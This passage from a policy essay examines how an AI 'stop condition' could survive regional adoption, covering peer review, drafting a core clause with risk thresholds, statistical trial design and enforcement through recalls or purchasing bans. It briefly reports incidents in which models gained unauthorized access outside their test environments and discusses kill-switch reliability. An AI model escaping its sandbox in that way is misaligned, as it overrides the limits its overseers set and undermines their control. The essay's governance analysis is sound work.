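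Peer review, as in the mutual evaluations of money-laundering controls, would show whether governments carry out their duties. Reviewers from Kenya could check whether Singapore inspects its data centres, and reviewers from Singapore could do the same in Kenya. But peer review takes trained people away from ministries that have few, and it can reward paperwork over results. ASEAN's members would probably resist a compulsory version. Wong suggests that small groups of interested countries from different regions take the lead, which would allow peer review to begin without all of ASEAN's members.

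Insider proponents should join negotiations while the text is still open. A government that signs a finished declaration can defend it at home, but it cannot point to a clause it wrote. Kenya and Singapore, for example, could raise regional objections during drafting, before they become reasons for pruning. Negotiations would take longer and the result might be softer, and neighbours might still see either country as speaking for outsiders rather than for them.

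Scheduled revisions can help a norm keep up with rapid change, but each one gives opponents a chance to weaken the text. Drafters could limit this risk by keeping an old threshold in force until members agree on a new one, and by requiring a larger majority to loosen a rule than to tighten it. But an outdated threshold might then restrict harmless models for months.

Someone also has to keep a single authoritative version. The Paris declaration already exists in two versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. The version that the Dutch government published the next day adds "verification". It also adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the signatories and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian page says that the statement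 is open to new endorsements and is being updated, which probably explains why the lists of signatories differ. It doesn't explain why governments added "verification", one of the declaration's most important words, or whether earlier signatories agreed to it.

### The stop condition, rewritten

The Seoul stop condition relies on each company's own thresholds and judgements. A version meant to survive regional adoption could have a core like this:

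1. If a frontier model crosses a threshold in the annex, its developer shall not train it further, use it internally or release it until an independent evaluator confirms that the safeguards meet the annex's standard.
2. Until then, the developer may run the model only to test it or make it safer.
3. If a developer has not tested a model for a listed danger, it shall treat the model as having crossed that threshold.
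4. The conduct of other developers does not suspend these duties.
5. Regions may add to these rules but may not remove any of them.

The annex would contain the details that need frequent revision, including thresholds. One threshold might concern biological weapons. Evaluators would give people without specialist training a harmless stand-in for a difficult laboratory task. The model would meet the threshold if people using it succeeded at least twice as often as people using only a search engine. If 10% of the search group and 20% of the model group succeeded, the model would just meet the threshold.

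Even under this rule, drafters would have to decide whether an uncertain result counts for or against the developer. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or five percentage points. A true gap of ten points would therefore appear as less than five, or more than fifteen, in about one trial in three. Cautious drafters would write the annex to require a larger trial, or to treat the model as over the threshold unless the result clearly showed otherwise.

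A second, simpler threshold could be a model gaining unauthorized access to a system outside its test environment. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would have crossed this threshold. Each company would have had to stop using the model for other work until an outsider had checked the repair.

Each region would choose at least one way to enforce the core. It could bar or recall a model, as the EU can. Its governments could refuse to buy from a developer in breach, which requires no common regulator and might suit ASEAN and the African Union, or they could make data-centre permits conditional on operators shutting down a model when the rule applies. Regions could also add thresholds for local dangers, such as automated scams, and require tests in their own languages. A region relying on functional equivalence would have to show that its method kept the same models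 out of use.

Pruning is harder with this wording because the threshold and its consequence are in the same sentence. Deleting one makes the other meaningless, and anyone comparing the texts would notice. The fifth rule also gives other governments grounds to say that a region has not adopted the norm. But it cannot stop a region from writing its own guide without the clause, as ASEAN could do now. A region might also choose the purchasing option because its governments buy very little AI.

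**Redefinition** is a more immediate danger, as the Paris Declaration shows. In it, developers commit to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can halt a model they control, including during training and in-house use. The scope is wider than in Seoul, which is an improvement. But a company could install a shutdown switch, never use it and still keep its promise, because the declaration does not tie the switch to a level of risk. Balakrishnan had questioned whether such switches were reliable, and said that any AI developer who claimed "absolute control of the kill switch" was fooling people.

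Under the rewritten clause, a working switch would be one means of stopping but would not be enough for compliance. The clause also has vague terms that a developer could exploit. It could describe a wide release as a "test", pay an "independent" evaluator who always agrees, or argue that its model is no longer "frontier" because a rival has a better one. The annex would have to define these terms, and a body other than the developer would have to settle disputes about them. If each region interpreted "independent" for itself, developers would go to whichever evaluator was easiest to satisfy.

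Non-enforcement is the most serious weakness. A government might announce that it will not buy from developers in breach, then renew its contract because its hospitals depend on the model. Peer review could expose this but not prevent it. A rule modelled on the Montreal Protocol would help. Purchasing bans would start only once enough large buyers had joined, so no government would give up a useful model alone. Buyers could switch at moderate cost if another leading developer with a comparable model kept the rules, but if all the leading developers broke them, the ban would be as expensive to keep as the Kyoto Protocol was.

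Neither purchasing bans nor recalls would affect a developer that trains a model in its own country and uses it only internally. It has no foreign sales to lose, and if it owns its data centres at home, no foreign government can withdraw a permit. Only its home government could enforce the clause, which for most of the strongest models means the United States or China.
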